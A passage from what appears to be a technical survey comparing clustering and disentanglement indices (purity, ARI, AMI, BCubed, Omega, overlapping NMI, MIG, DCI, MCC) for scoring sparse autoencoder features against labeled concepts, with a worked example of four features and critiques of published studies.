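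Which feature is most active on an input can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a feature's activations and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstructed activation unchanged, but it can change which feature is most active. Decoder directions should therefore have equal length before activations are compared across features.

In the formulas below, N is the number of inputs, n_ij the number with feature i and label j, a_i the number with feature i, and b_j the number with label j. The indices fall into three families, which match groups, count pairs of inputs, or measure information.

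### Matching groups: purity, inverse purity and the F-measure

Purity gives each feature its commonest label and measures the share of inputs that carry the label of their feature:

purity = (1/N) Σ_i max_j n_ij

In the example, purity is (40 + 40 + 25 + 25) / 150 = 0.87. The only errors are the 20 cat texts, which A groups with 40 texts about other animals. For a single feature, purity is the precision for its most common label.

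Inverse purity swaps the roles. It finds the feature that holds most of each label's inputs:

inverse purity = (1/N) Σ_j max_i n_ij

Inverse purity is (40 + 20 + 40 + 25) / 150 = 0.83, because C and D each hold only half of the legal texts. Purity does not penalize this split, so merging C and D would leave purity at 0.87 but raise inverse purity to 1.00.

The clustering F-measure takes the best F1 that any feature reaches for each label and averages over labels, weighted by their size:

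F = Σ_j (b_j/N) · max_i [2n_ij / (a_i + b_j)]

The best F1 scores are 1.00 for dog, 0.50 for cat, 0.80 for other animal and 0.67 for legal, and their weighted average is 0.77. Apart from the weighting, this is the best-match rule from the previous section.

Purity is known to tend to rise as groups get smaller. If every text had its own feature, each group would contain one text and purity would be 1.00, even though no feature would represent anything general. Inverse purity would be 4/150, or 0.03. A large dictionary partly approaches this extreme, so high purity means little without the number of features.

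### Counting pairs: the Rand index and ARI

The Rand index looks at pairs of inputs. A pair counts as an agreement if the two inputs share both a feature and a label, or share neither. The 150 texts form 150 · 149 / 2 = 11,175 pairs:

| | Same label | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| **Same feature** | 2,350 | 800 |
| **Different feature** | 625 | 7,400 |

Each of the 800 pairs contains a cat text and a text about another animal, both under A. Each of the 625 pairs contains one legal text under C and another under D. The Rand index is (2,350 + 7,400) / 11,175 = 0.87.

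That sounds good, but most pairs differ in both feature and label whatever the features do. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts what chance would give. Let P_f be the number of pairs that share a feature (3,150), P_l the number that share a label (2,975), P_both the number that share both (2,350) and T the number of all pairs. Now shuffle the texts at random among the features, keeping the size of every group fixed. A share P_f/T of all pairs still ends up together, so on average P_f · P_l / T pairs share both feature and label. This is the chance term in

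ARI = (P_both − P_f·P_l/T) / (½(P_f + P_l) − P_f·P_l/T)

The chance term is about 839 pairs, and the ARI is (2,350 − 839) / (3,062.5 − 839) = 0.68. Identical groupings score 1, shuffled ones score 0 on average, and those that agree less than chance score below 0. In this example, shuffling the texts would give an average Rand index of 0.60, so chance accounts for most of the 0.87.

### Measuring information: NMI, AMI and variation of information

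The third family measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. The entropy of the labels is the uncertainty about a random text's label, measured here in bits:

H(labels) = −Σ_j (b_j/N) log₂(b_j/N)

The entropy of the labels is 1.933 bits, and the same formula gives 1.899 bits for the features. The conditional entropy H(labels | features) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the feature is known. Only feature A leaves the label uncertain. It covers 0.4 of the texts, and its labels split one-third to two-thirds, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so H(labels | features) is 0.4 · 0.918 = 0.367 bits. Only the label "legal" leaves the feature uncertain. It covers a third of the texts, and their feature is C or D equally often, which has an entropy of one bit, so H(features | labels) is 0.333 bits.

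Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, and it is the same in both directions:

MI = H(labels) − H(labels | features) = H(features) − H(features | labels) = 1.566 bits

The other indices in this family rearrange these quantities:

- Homogeneity = 1 − H(labels | features) / H(labels) = 0.81. It is 1 if every feature holds only one label.
- Completeness = 1 − H(features | labels) / H(features) = 0.82. It is 1 if every label lies within one feature.
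- NMI = MI / ½(H(labels) + H(features)) = 0.82. With this denominator, NMI is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness.
- Variation of information (VI) = H(labels | features) + H(features | labels) = 0.70 bits. It is a distance, so 0 means identical groupings.

Meila (2007), in *Comparing clusterings*, introduced variation of information (VI) as the information lost and gained in changing from one clustering to another. She showed that VI is a metric, so the distance between two clusterings is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

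Homogeneity and completeness are the most useful of these indices for diagnosis. They resemble precision and recall, but they depend on every label in a group, not just the most common one. Low homogeneity suggests that features mix concepts, and low completeness suggests that concepts are split across features.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance in the same way as ARI:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½(H(labels) + H(features)) − E[MI])

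E[MI] is the average mutual information after shuffling, again with fixed group sizes. Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *FastAMI*, give it as a sum over every feature i, every label j and every possible overlap n:

E[MI] = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_n (n/N) · log₂(N·n / (a_i·b_j)) · P(n)

P(n) is the probability that exactly n of the a_i inputs in group i carry label j after the shuffle. It follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a bag without putting anything back:

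P(n) = C(b_j, n) · C(N − b_j, a_i − n) / C(N, a_i)

C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. In the example, E[MI] is about 0.04 bits, so AMI is 0.81, almost the same as NMI. The correction becomes large when there are many groups with few inputs in each. If every text has a different feature, NMI is 0.42 but AMI is 0.

NMI and AMI also depend on the denominator. Some researchers use the average of the two entropies, some the larger and some the geometric mean. The choice makes little difference when the groupings have similar entropies, as they do here. But when each text has its own feature, NMI is 0.42 with the average, 0.27 with the larger entropy and 1.00 with the smaller, so readers need to know which denominator a paper used.

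Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) showed in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* that ARI and AMI are special cases of one formula with an adjustable parameter q. ARI is the case q = 2, and AMI is the limit as q approaches 1. They recommend ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when the sizes are unbalanced and some groups are small. Labeled concepts usually differ a lot in frequency, so this advice favours AMI for most interpretability data.

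AMI is slowest to compute in this situation. In tests by Klede and colleagues on 5,000 data points, the exact calculation took nearly 100 times as long with 4,500 groups as with 500. They instead estimate E[MI] by random sampling, which was fastest when there were many small groups and met its target error of 1% on average.

### Why silent inputs swamp the score

All these scores leave out the 850 texts that are about neither animals nor law, because no feature fires on them and so they have no most active feature. They can be included by putting them in an extra group called "silent" and labeling them "neither". Nearly every score then rises sharply, because that group matches that label perfectly.

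The table adds a useless SAE as a baseline to show how much of the new score is meaningful. This SAE's single feature fires on all 150 labeled texts, so it can't distinguish one label from another. The last column shows the SAE with one feature per text.

| Index | A to D, 150 texts | A to D, 1,000 texts | Catch-all, 150 texts | Catch-all, 1,000 texts | One feature per text, 150 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
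| Purity | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Inverse purity | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| F-measure | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Rand | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ARI | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Homogeneity | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| NMI | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| AMI | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
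| VI (bits, lower is better) | 0.70 | 0.11 | 1.93 | 0.29 | 5.30 |

The catch-all feature gets an ARI of 0.96 on the full set of texts. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the feature does tell labeled texts from unlabeled ones better than chance, even though that isn't what the researcher wanted to know.

ARI is affected most because it counts pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of a group's size. The silent texts are 85% of the inputs, but 98% of all pairs contain at least one of them. Only the remaining 2%, or 11,175 pairs, test whether the features can tell the labels apart. Purity averages over inputs, so the silent texts carry 85% of the weight. The information measures are affected least, but the split between silent and active texts still accounts for most of the information they measure.

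Giving each silent text its own group is no better. Purity stays at 0.98, but ARI drops from 0.99 to 0.0003, even though the features are identical, because the "neither" label is now split across 850 groups.

It is better to leave silent texts out, but the safest choice is probably to drop only those with no label and no firing feature, which are the true negatives that IoU and F1 also ignore. Keeping only labeled texts hides false alarms, as removing unlabeled inputs does in panoptic quality, and keeping only texts on which a feature fires hides missed cases.

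### Four constraints on a clustering index

Research on text clustering has produced four formal constraints for choosing between the indices. Each constraint describes two groupings, one intuitively better than the other, and an index satisfies it if it scores the better grouping higher.

1. **Homogeneity.** Splitting a group that mixes two labels into two groups with one label each should raise the score. For example, A could split into a cat feature and a feature for other animals.
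2. **Completeness.** Merging two groups that contain only the same label should raise the score, as when C and D become one legal feature.
3. **Rag bag.** A stray input does less harm in a group that is already a jumble than in a clean one.
4. **Size against quantity.** One small error in a large group is better than many small errors in small groups. Losing one text from a group of five should cost less than splitting four groups of two.

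In this table "yes" means that the index always meets the constraint:

| Index | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size against quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | yes | no | no | no |
| Inverse purity | no | no | no | yes |
| F-measure | no | no | no | yes |
| Rand and ARI | yes | yes | no | no |
| NMI and VI | yes | yes | no | yes |
| BCubed F | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The F-measure fails because it scores each label only by its best feature, so changes in other features may not affect it. The Rand index and ARI fail the fourth constraint because the two errors described there each break exactly four pairs.

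BCubed is the only index here that meets all four. It computes precision and recall for each input, then averages each over all inputs. An input's precision is the share of its group that has its label, and its recall is the share of inputs with its label that are in its group. In the example, BCubed precision is 0.82 and recall is 0.83, which combine to an F of 0.83.

BCubed satisfies the rag bag constraint, but NMI does not. Suppose an SAE has a junk feature that fires on 40 texts, each with a different label, and one more text with its own label must be assigned to a feature. Adding it to the junk feature lowers the total of the individual precisions by 1.00, while adding it to feature B lowers the total by 1.95. Purity, ARI, NMI and VI are the same either way. BCubed seems right for interpretability, since a researcher can ignore one junk feature more easily than spot impurities in many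 good ones.

An index that meets the constraints can still mislead, because none of them accounts for chance agreement or for most texts being silent. For example, adding the 850 silent texts raises the BCubed F from 0.83 to 0.97.

### Clusters of activations and linguistic labels

These indices work best when each input has exactly one label and belongs to exactly one group. For example, a token usually has one part of speech, and a photograph in a classification dataset has one class. The groups can come from running an ordinary clustering algorithm on the model's activations, without an SAE.

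In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) collected about 210,000 word tokens from news text and sorted their activations in each layer of the language model BERT into 1,000 clusters. They counted a cluster as aligned with a linguistic label if at least 90% of its tokens carried that label, which amounts to a purity threshold for each cluster. In the last layer, 30% of clusters aligned with a part of speech, 23% with a pattern of capital letters, and 10% with a semantic tag. Fewer than 10% aligned with labels from each of the other sets.

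Clusters could be meaningful even when alignment was low. Annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters from the last layer (87%) to be meaningful. Many had fine-grained themes that no existing set of labels covered.

When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine coarse classes, alignment rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser categories than the standard tags. That may be true, but merging labels can never lower a cluster's purity, so alignment could not have fallen. In the running example, merging dog, cat and other animal into "animal" raises purity from 0.87 to 1.00 but lowers ARI from 0.68 to 0.48, because the merged label is now split between A and B. An index that also penalises splitting would have been a fairer test of which set of tags BERT follows.

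Purity was still a sensible choice for their main purpose. BERT had one cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages and another of decimal numbers used for money. Both consist of cardinal numbers, so both have high purity. ARI or completeness would penalize the separation, even though it is a finer distinction than the tags can express.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, extended the method to seven models and averaged over all layers. The share of clusters that aligned with at least one human-defined concept ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. The high score is less impressive than it looks because much of it came from clusters of words that share a string of letters. Sajjad and colleagues attribute these clusters to how multilingual models split words into small pieces. A cluster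 also needs to match only one of many sets of labels, so adding more sets can raise the share but never lower it.

The printed formula divides the overlap by the number of words in the human-defined concept, which would make it a recall score. This is probably a mistake, since a single cluster out of 1,000 could hardly contain 90% of all nouns. Dividing by the number of words in the cluster, as in the earlier paper, fits the results much better.

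### Word categories and sets of SAE features

The clearest use of AMI has been on word categories from psychology. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as "robin" under "bird", from classic experiments on how people categorise things. They clustered the items by their representations in more than 40 models, using as many clusters as human categories. AMI averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

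Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the test with SAEs. They avoided the rule of one feature per input. For each word they took the whole set of active features, measured the similarity of two words by the IoU of their sets, and clustered the words by that similarity. Only the final clusters had to be free of overlap. They compared the result with clusters based on the cosine similarity of the model's ordinary activations, taking the best layer in each case:

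| Model | AMI, ordinary activations | AMI, SAE feature sets (range over SAEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Across all eight models, only 4 of the 35 SAEs did better than ordinary activations, and all four were Gemma SAEs of the least sparse type. Bolik and colleagues conclude that sets of SAE features recover human categories no better than ordinary activations do.

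The result is convincing evidence that features that look interpretable individually may not group words as people do. It is weaker evidence that SAEs lose category information, because the comparison changes both the representation and the similarity measure. Cosine similarity uses the size of every activation, whereas the SAE sets record only which features are on. Computing cosine similarity between SAE activations would separate the two effects.

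AMI values are also hard to compare across papers, and comparisons within one paper are much safer. For input embeddings, Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of 0.45. Bolik and colleagues found only 0.06 to 0.12, yet call this consistent with the earlier work. The two groups used different clustering algorithms and mostly different models, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

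*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that neither SAE features nor ordinary text embeddings recovered the labels of datasets sorted by sentiment and emotion. According to the paper, SAE-based clusters may miss the labels because an SAE can have many features for sadness and few for surprise. Clustering may then separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

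### Purity scores for SAE features

Little published work seems to score individual SAE features against labels with ARI, NMI or AMI. Purity is more common, but usually in a version that doesn't require each input to have only one feature.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) calculates the purity of each feature over all the inputs that activate it, then averages over the features that activate on at least one input. One input can therefore count towards many features. The average gives every feature equal weight, so A's low purity of 0.67 counts no more than the perfect scores of the smaller C and D, and the running example would score 0.92 instead of 0.87. A second version weights each input by how strongly it activates the feature.

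*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures purity only on the image patches that activate a feature most. It also reports coverage, the share of classes for which at least one feature reaches a given average precision. Unlike purity, coverage penalises missing concepts, as an average over concepts does.

*SPARC* (2025) uses the Open Images dataset, where an image can have several labels, and finds the most common label among the images that activate a feature most strongly. A broad label such as "person" could give high purity to a feature that detects something else in pictures of people. The paper warns that high purity doesn't imply a perfect concept neuron and that low purity doesn't rule one out, because the labels are incomplete and may be too coarse.

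Researchers also cluster the features themselves, which avoids the overlap problem because each feature can belong to just one cluster. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) labels each feature by the kind of token it mostly responds to (alphabetic, numeric, symbolic or mixed) and calculates the purity of feature clusters. Purity can never be lower than the share of the most common label. If 80% of features were alphabetic, even random clusters would have a purity of at least 0.80.

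*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses normalized mutual information (NMI) to build clusters rather than score them. It treats each feature as splitting the inputs into "on" and "off" groups, calculates the NMI between every two features, and links the top 1% of pairs. An algorithm that finds densely linked groups then produced 814 clusters of at least four features. Nobody compared these clusters with human labels, so the NMI values describe how the features fire together but not what the features mean.

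Researchers may prefer to score features individually even when one side of the comparison is a clean set of clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compared SAE features with 510 token clusters found by a different interpretability method. A feature matched a cluster if it fired on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens, and 259 clusters (51%) had a match. Most of the matching features fired on less than 5% of tokens from random clusters. This method measures recall and checks for false alarms, and it allows several features to fire on the same token.

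## Scores for features and concepts that overlap

Partition indices don't suit most SAEs, because dozens of features can fire on one input and labels such as "dog" and "animal" are nested. Treating each combination of active features as its own group doesn't solve the problem. If 20 out of 10,000 features fire on each input, almost every input has a unique combination and is therefore alone in its group, so AMI is close to 0 whatever the features detect.

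Researchers who look for communities in networks have the same problem, since one person can belong to several social circles. They use the term "cover" for a set of groups that may overlap. The survey *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) names overlapping NMI and the Omega index as the most widely used scores for comparing covers. Research on text clustering has added a third score, extended BCubed.

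### Extended BCubed

Ordinary BCubed checks only whether two texts share a group and a label, while the extended version counts how many of each they share. For any two texts, let s_f be the number of features that fire on both and s_l the number of concepts that both carry. Then

pair precision = min(s_f, s_l) / s_f, for pairs with at least one feature in common

pair recall = min(s_f, s_l) / s_l, for pairs with at least one concept in common

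Each text's score is the average over all the texts it can be paired with, including itself, and the overall score is the average of these scores. If no features or concepts overlap, the result equals ordinary BCubed.

On the 150 labeled texts with all four concepts, precision is 1.00, because any two texts that share a feature also share at least one concept. Recall is lower:

| Text | Pairs and their recall | Average |
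|---|---|---|
| Dog (40) | 40 dog texts at 0.5, 60 other animal texts at 0 | 0.20 |
| Cat (20) | 20 cat texts at 0.5, 40 other animals at 1, 40 dog texts at 0 | 0.50 |
| Other animal (40) | 60 cat and other animal texts at 1, 40 dog texts at 0 | 0.60 |
| Legal (50) | 25 texts with the same feature at 1, 25 at 0 | 0.50 |

Two dog texts share two concepts, "dog" and "animal", but only one feature, B, so their pair recall is 0.5. Recall weighted by the number of texts is 0.45, and F is 0.62.

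Repairing one fault at a time shows where the missing 0.55 comes from. If A also fired on the dog texts, recall would rise by 0.37, so absorption causes about two thirds of the loss. Merging C and D would add 0.17, which is the loss from splitting. The missing cat feature accounts for only the last 0.01, even though cats are one of the four concepts, because cats are rare and A already links each cat text to the others. The score therefore changes very little when a rare concept inside a common one has no feature of its own.

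Extended BCubed has a big advantage for SAEs because it ignores silent texts, which have no label and no active feature. These texts share no labels or active features with any text, so adding all 850 of them leaves F at 0.62.

It doesn't correct for chance, though. A single useless feature that fires on all 150 texts gets a precision of 0.56, a recall of 0.93 and an F of 0.70, so it scores higher than the four real features.

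Another weakness is that the score counts shared groups without checking which groups they are. Adding an exact copy of B raises F from 0.62 to 0.67, because two dog texts then share two features, which matches the number of concepts they share. The score treats the copy as if it were the animal feature that the SAE lacks. Rosales-Méndez and Ramírez-Cruz (2013), in *CICE-BCubed*, give an extreme case with six objects and six groups. Every pair of objects shares the right number of groups, so the clustering gets a perfect score even though none of its groups appears in the correct answer.

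They multiply each pair's score by the average IoU between each group containing the pair and that group's best match, so only an identical clustering can score 1. The computation is slow, with a worst-case time that grows as n³ log n for n objects. The multiplication also wouldn't remove the reward for copying B, because the recall of a pair of dog texts would still double from 0.40 to 0.80.

Even so, extended BCubed is much harder to game than purity. In a 2007 competition to group web pages by which of several people with the same name they mentioned, a fake entry put all the pages in one group and also gave each page its own group. It came second out of 16 on purity and inverse purity, and last on extended BCubed. The big group lowered its BCubed score because it mixed many different people. But in the running example, where two thirds of the texts share a concept, the same trick would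 still score 0.70 on extended BCubed.

### The Omega index

The Omega index extends the adjusted Rand index to covers. Two groupings agree on a pair of texts if the pair shares exactly the same number of groups in both. If T is the number of pairs, and F_j and L_j are the numbers of pairs that share exactly j features and exactly j concepts, then

observed agreement = (number of pairs with s_f = s_l) / T

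expected agreement = Σ_j F_j · L_j / T²

Omega = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, 7,180 of the 11,175 pairs agree, a fraction of 0.64. The fraction expected by chance is 0.45, so Omega is 0.35. The catch-all feature scores exactly 0, which makes Omega clearly better than extended BCubed in this case.

Omega's drawback is that it gives no credit for near matches. Two dog texts share two concepts but only one feature, so Omega counts the pair as a complete miss. Deleting feature B, a perfect dog detector, therefore raises Omega slightly, from 0.347 to 0.348. *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers* (DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge, 2026) calls the index "quite harsh" for this reason. The problem is serious for nested labels, because a feature for a narrow concept doesn't count unless another feature matches the broad concept.

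Rabbany and Zaïane (2014), in *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities*, replace the all-or-nothing comparison with squared differences. Summed over pairs, their version of the adjusted Rand index is

1 − Σ(s_f − s_l)² / (Σs_f² + Σs_l² − 2 · Σs_f · Σs_l / T)

This equals the ordinary ARI when nothing overlaps. It gives the four features 0.51 and drops to 0.25 without B, as it should.

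Silent texts also distort Omega, since it counts two silent texts as agreeing because they share nothing. On all 1,000 texts, Omega is 0.57 for the four features and 0.65 for the catch-all, so the useless catch-all feature again scores higher, despite the correction for chance.

### Overlapping NMI

Overlapping NMI treats each concept and each feature as a separate list of yes-or-no values. *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms* (McDaid, Greene and Hurley, 2011) describes one version of this score.

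1. Calculate the entropy of every concept's list and add these up to get H(X). Do the same for the features to get H(Y).
2. For each concept, find the feature that leaves the least uncertainty about it. Ignore features whose firings look more like the reverse of the concept than like the concept itself, since a reversed pattern can be just as informative as a matching one. The sum of the remaining uncertainties is H(X|Y).
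3. Repeat step 2 with the roles swapped to get H(Y|X).
4. Calculate I = ½[H(X) − H(X|Y) + H(Y) − H(Y|X)] and divide it by the larger of H(X) and H(Y).

On the 150 texts, H(X) is 3.240 bits, H(Y) is 3.108, H(X|Y) is 1.564 and H(Y|X) is 1.314. These values give I = 1.735 bits and a score of 0.54.

The division in step 4 matters a great deal. The original version of the score, from 2009, was in essence

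1 − ½[H(X|Y)/H(X) + H(Y|X)/H(Y)]

McDaid and colleagues noticed that the old formula gives at least 0.5 to any cover whose groups all have a perfect match, however many other groups it misses. They tested the old formula and their own on 200 objects in 20 equal groups. With only one group found, the old formula gave about 0.5. Theirs started near 0 and rose in a straight line to 1 as more groups were added. In the running example, the old formula gives 0.55 to the four features together and 0.66 to feature B alone. The newer formula gives B 0.29. DeWolfe and colleagues count five possible denominators in all.

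The next table shows how the three scores respond to changes in the example, using the 150 labeled texts:

| Features | Extended BCubed F | Omega | Overlapping NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| B removed | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Copy of B added | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C and D merged | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| A also fires on dog texts | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| One catch-all feature | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

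Overlapping NMI works best here. It drops sharply without B, barely rises with the copy, and is zero for the catch-all. On all 1,000 texts, the four features still score higher than the catch-all, 0.61 to 0.41.

Its weakness is that it considers only the best match for each group and ignores how the rest of the group is spread. Rabbany and Zaïane show that this can reverse a ranking. They compared two clusterings with the same correct answer. None of the three had overlapping groups, so ordinary NMI also applied. Ordinary NMI scored the first clustering higher, by 0.78 to 0.71, while McDaid and colleagues' version scored the second higher, by 0.61 to 0.53. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which scores groups of words derived from language models, uses extended BCubed instead because overlapping NMI depends on matching.

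DeWolfe and colleagues disagree that this is a fault. They see no reason to penalize a leftover part more when it is scattered over many groups than when it is concentrated in one, and matching also shows which groups failed. Their score finds each group's best IoU in both directions and averages these values, weighted by group size. It gives the four features 0.65, or 0.50 when B is removed, and gives the catch-all 0.56. Their argument is persuasive for interpretability, since researchers usually want to know which concepts an SAE has missed. But they also add a term for objects that belong to no group, and SAE researchers should leave it out because including the 850 silent texts would raise the score from 0.65 to 0.95.

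The choice of index can also affect the conclusions of real comparisons. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (Pizzorno, 2026) tested four methods for finding overlapping communities against a baseline that puts each node in one community. Only one method beat the baseline on average, and the size of its lead varied with the index.

### The mutual information gap

Disentanglement scores can also measure how well features match concepts. They are used on data generated from known factors, such as the shape, size and position of an object in an artificial image, and they test whether each learned feature tracks one factor. Labeled concepts can take the place of the factors. Because factors can occur in any combination, these scores don't require concepts to divide the data into non-overlapping groups.

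The mutual information gap (MIG) finds the two features that are most informative about each concept and compares them:

MIG = average over concepts of [I(best feature; concept) − I(second-best feature; concept)] / H(concept)

I is mutual information and H is entropy. A gap of 1 means that one feature determines the concept and no other feature has any mutual information with it. The table gives the values in bits for all 1,000 texts, counting each feature as on or off. The last column shows what the gap would be if A also fired on the dog texts.

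| Concept | Best feature | Second best | Gap | Gap with absorption repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | A, 0.230 | B, 0.145 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Dog | B, 0.242 | A, 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Cat | A, 0.086 | B, 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Legal | C, 0.119 | D, 0.119 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean | | | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The gap for "legal" is zero because the concept is split between C and D, which are equally informative, even though together they identify every legal text. An uneven split of 30 and 20 texts would give 0.18, and a single feature for all 50 would give 0.98. An exact copy of B would also reduce the gap for "dog" to zero. "Cat" has no feature of its own but still scores a high 0.60, because no other feature is nearly as informative about it as A.

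The last column shows a more serious problem for SAE research. Repairing the absorption gives "animal" a perfect feature and leaves "dog" with one, yet the mean MIG falls. Once A fires on every animal text, it carries information about dogs, because only animal texts can be dog texts. MIG can therefore be higher with absorption than without it, at least when one concept falls within another.

Any correlation between concepts, including nesting, has this effect. Take two concepts that are each present in half of all inputs, with a perfect feature for each. If the concepts are unrelated, both gaps are 1. If their correlation is 0.8, they agree on 90% of inputs, so the feature for one removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the other. Both gaps then fall to 0.47, even though both features are still perfect.

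### DCI

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Researchers train a predictor for each concept on all the features, then read off how much the predictor relies on each feature. This gives a table of importances R_ij for feature i and concept j. With d concepts and m features:

- Disentanglement of feature i = 1 − H(row i) / log d, where H(row i) is the entropy of the feature's importances after scaling them to add up to 1. It is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one concept.
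- Completeness of concept j = 1 − H(column j) / log m. It is 1 if the predictor needs only one feature.
- Informativeness = how accurately the predictors work, for instance the average share of variance they explain.

The overall disentanglement and completeness are averages weighted by total importance.

In the example, a linear predictor for "animal" gives A and B a weight of 1 each. The predictor for "dog" uses only B, the one for "cat" gives A a weight of 1/3, and the one for "legal" gives C and D a weight of 1 each. Disentanglement is 0.71, because A and B each serve two concepts. Completeness is 0.63, because "animal" and "legal" each need two features and score 0.5. Informativeness is 0.83, because "cat" is the only concept that the features can't predict perfectly. If A also fired on the dog texts, disentanglement would rise to 0.77 and completeness to 0.71, so DCI correctly scores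 the case that MIG gets wrong.

Two problems remain for large SAEs. First, completeness divides by log m, so it barely penalizes splitting when the dictionary is large. A concept split evenly between two features scores 0.5 with four features in the dictionary but 0.92 with 10,000. Second, concepts that no feature predicts have almost no importance and therefore almost no weight in the scores. An SAE can miss most concepts and still score high on disentanglement and completeness, and only its informativeness would fall.

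### When factors are correlated

In 2019, Sepliarskaia and colleagues found that several of these scores disagree when used to compare methods, and warned against relying on just one. In the same year, Locatello and colleagues showed that a model cannot learn to separate the factors without labels unless its design or training data builds in suitable assumptions. This made trustworthy scores more important, because researchers could no longer assume that a model would separate the factors well.

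Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, looked for the conditions under which each score fails. They generated factor values and calculated features from them with fixed formulas instead of training models, so they knew in advance which features should score high. Some feature sets contained a scaled copy of each factor, which is perfect recovery, while others mixed all the factors in every feature. Most experiments used 1,000 samples, five factors and five random seeds.

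They found two opposite errors when the factors were correlated. MIG was too low for perfect features. With five or more factors, it fell from about 0.8 when the factors were independent to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. As expected from the two-concept example, correlation lowered the score just as poor recovery would. Correlation also partly affected DCI's disentanglement score, and that score dropped to nearly zero for even moderate mixing.

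The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which the study calculates from activations and factor values instead of directions, was too high for mixed features. The study's simplest case shows why. Suppose two features are identical, and each is the sum of two factors with correlation ρ. Each feature's correlation with either factor is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 for uncorrelated factors and 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, even though the features don't separate the factors at all. MCC matters most in practice because 25 of the 62 papers in the study's review of the field used it, while two used DCI and none used MIG.

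The table summarises these errors and the number of samples each score needed to become stable. R² is the share of each factor's variance explained by a predictor that uses all the features.

| Score | Error when factors are correlated | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | Too high for mixed features | About 100 in most settings |
| DCI disentanglement | Too low | At least 500 |
| MIG | Too low for perfect features | At least 500, and undefined at 50 |
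| R² | None, but it can't tell mixed features from separate ones | At least 500 if features are nonlinear |

Scores can also mislead when there are more features than factors. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several features, much as splitting does, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features per factor to 0.65 with ten, while disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. But for mixed features, disentanglement rose from 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to 0.80 with ten, so a large dictionary can look well separated when it isn't.

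The paper is inconsistent about how missing factors affect DCI's disentanglement score. In its proof and summary figure, the score is perfect even after nine of ten factors are lost, but the caption of another figure describes a steady decline. MCC stayed at 1.0 throughout because it scores only matched pairs.

Stable scores can still be wrong, as when MCC reached 0.83 for pure noise with half as many features as samples. Joshi and colleagues therefore call MCC unreliable when the number of features m exceeds a tenth of the number of samples n, but their own formula doesn't support that rule. It puts the score for noise at roughly √(2 ln m / n) or more, which is 0.21 for 10 features and 100 samples but 0.04 for 1,000 features and 10,000 samples, although the ratio is the same. Their other recommendation, to report the score of random features with the same m and n, is safer.

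The experiments also leave out discrete factors, which include yes-or-no labels like "dog". The errors probably go in the same direction for SAEs, since the two-concept example gives the same result for MIG, but the exact numbers may differ.

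## Correcting for chance and for the number of features

To score a concept, researchers usually search the whole dictionary for the feature that matches it best. The best match's score rises with the number of features searched, even if none of them is related to the concept. Many clustering indices have a related problem because they rise with the number of groups.

### How luck grows with the number of features

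Take 1,000 texts with a concept on 10 of them, and features that each fire on 10 texts picked at random. A feature that hits n of the 10 concept texts has an F1 of 2n / (10 + 10), or n/10. The number of hits follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also supplies the chance correction in AMI:

P(n) = C(10, n) · C(990, 10 − n) / C(1000, 10)

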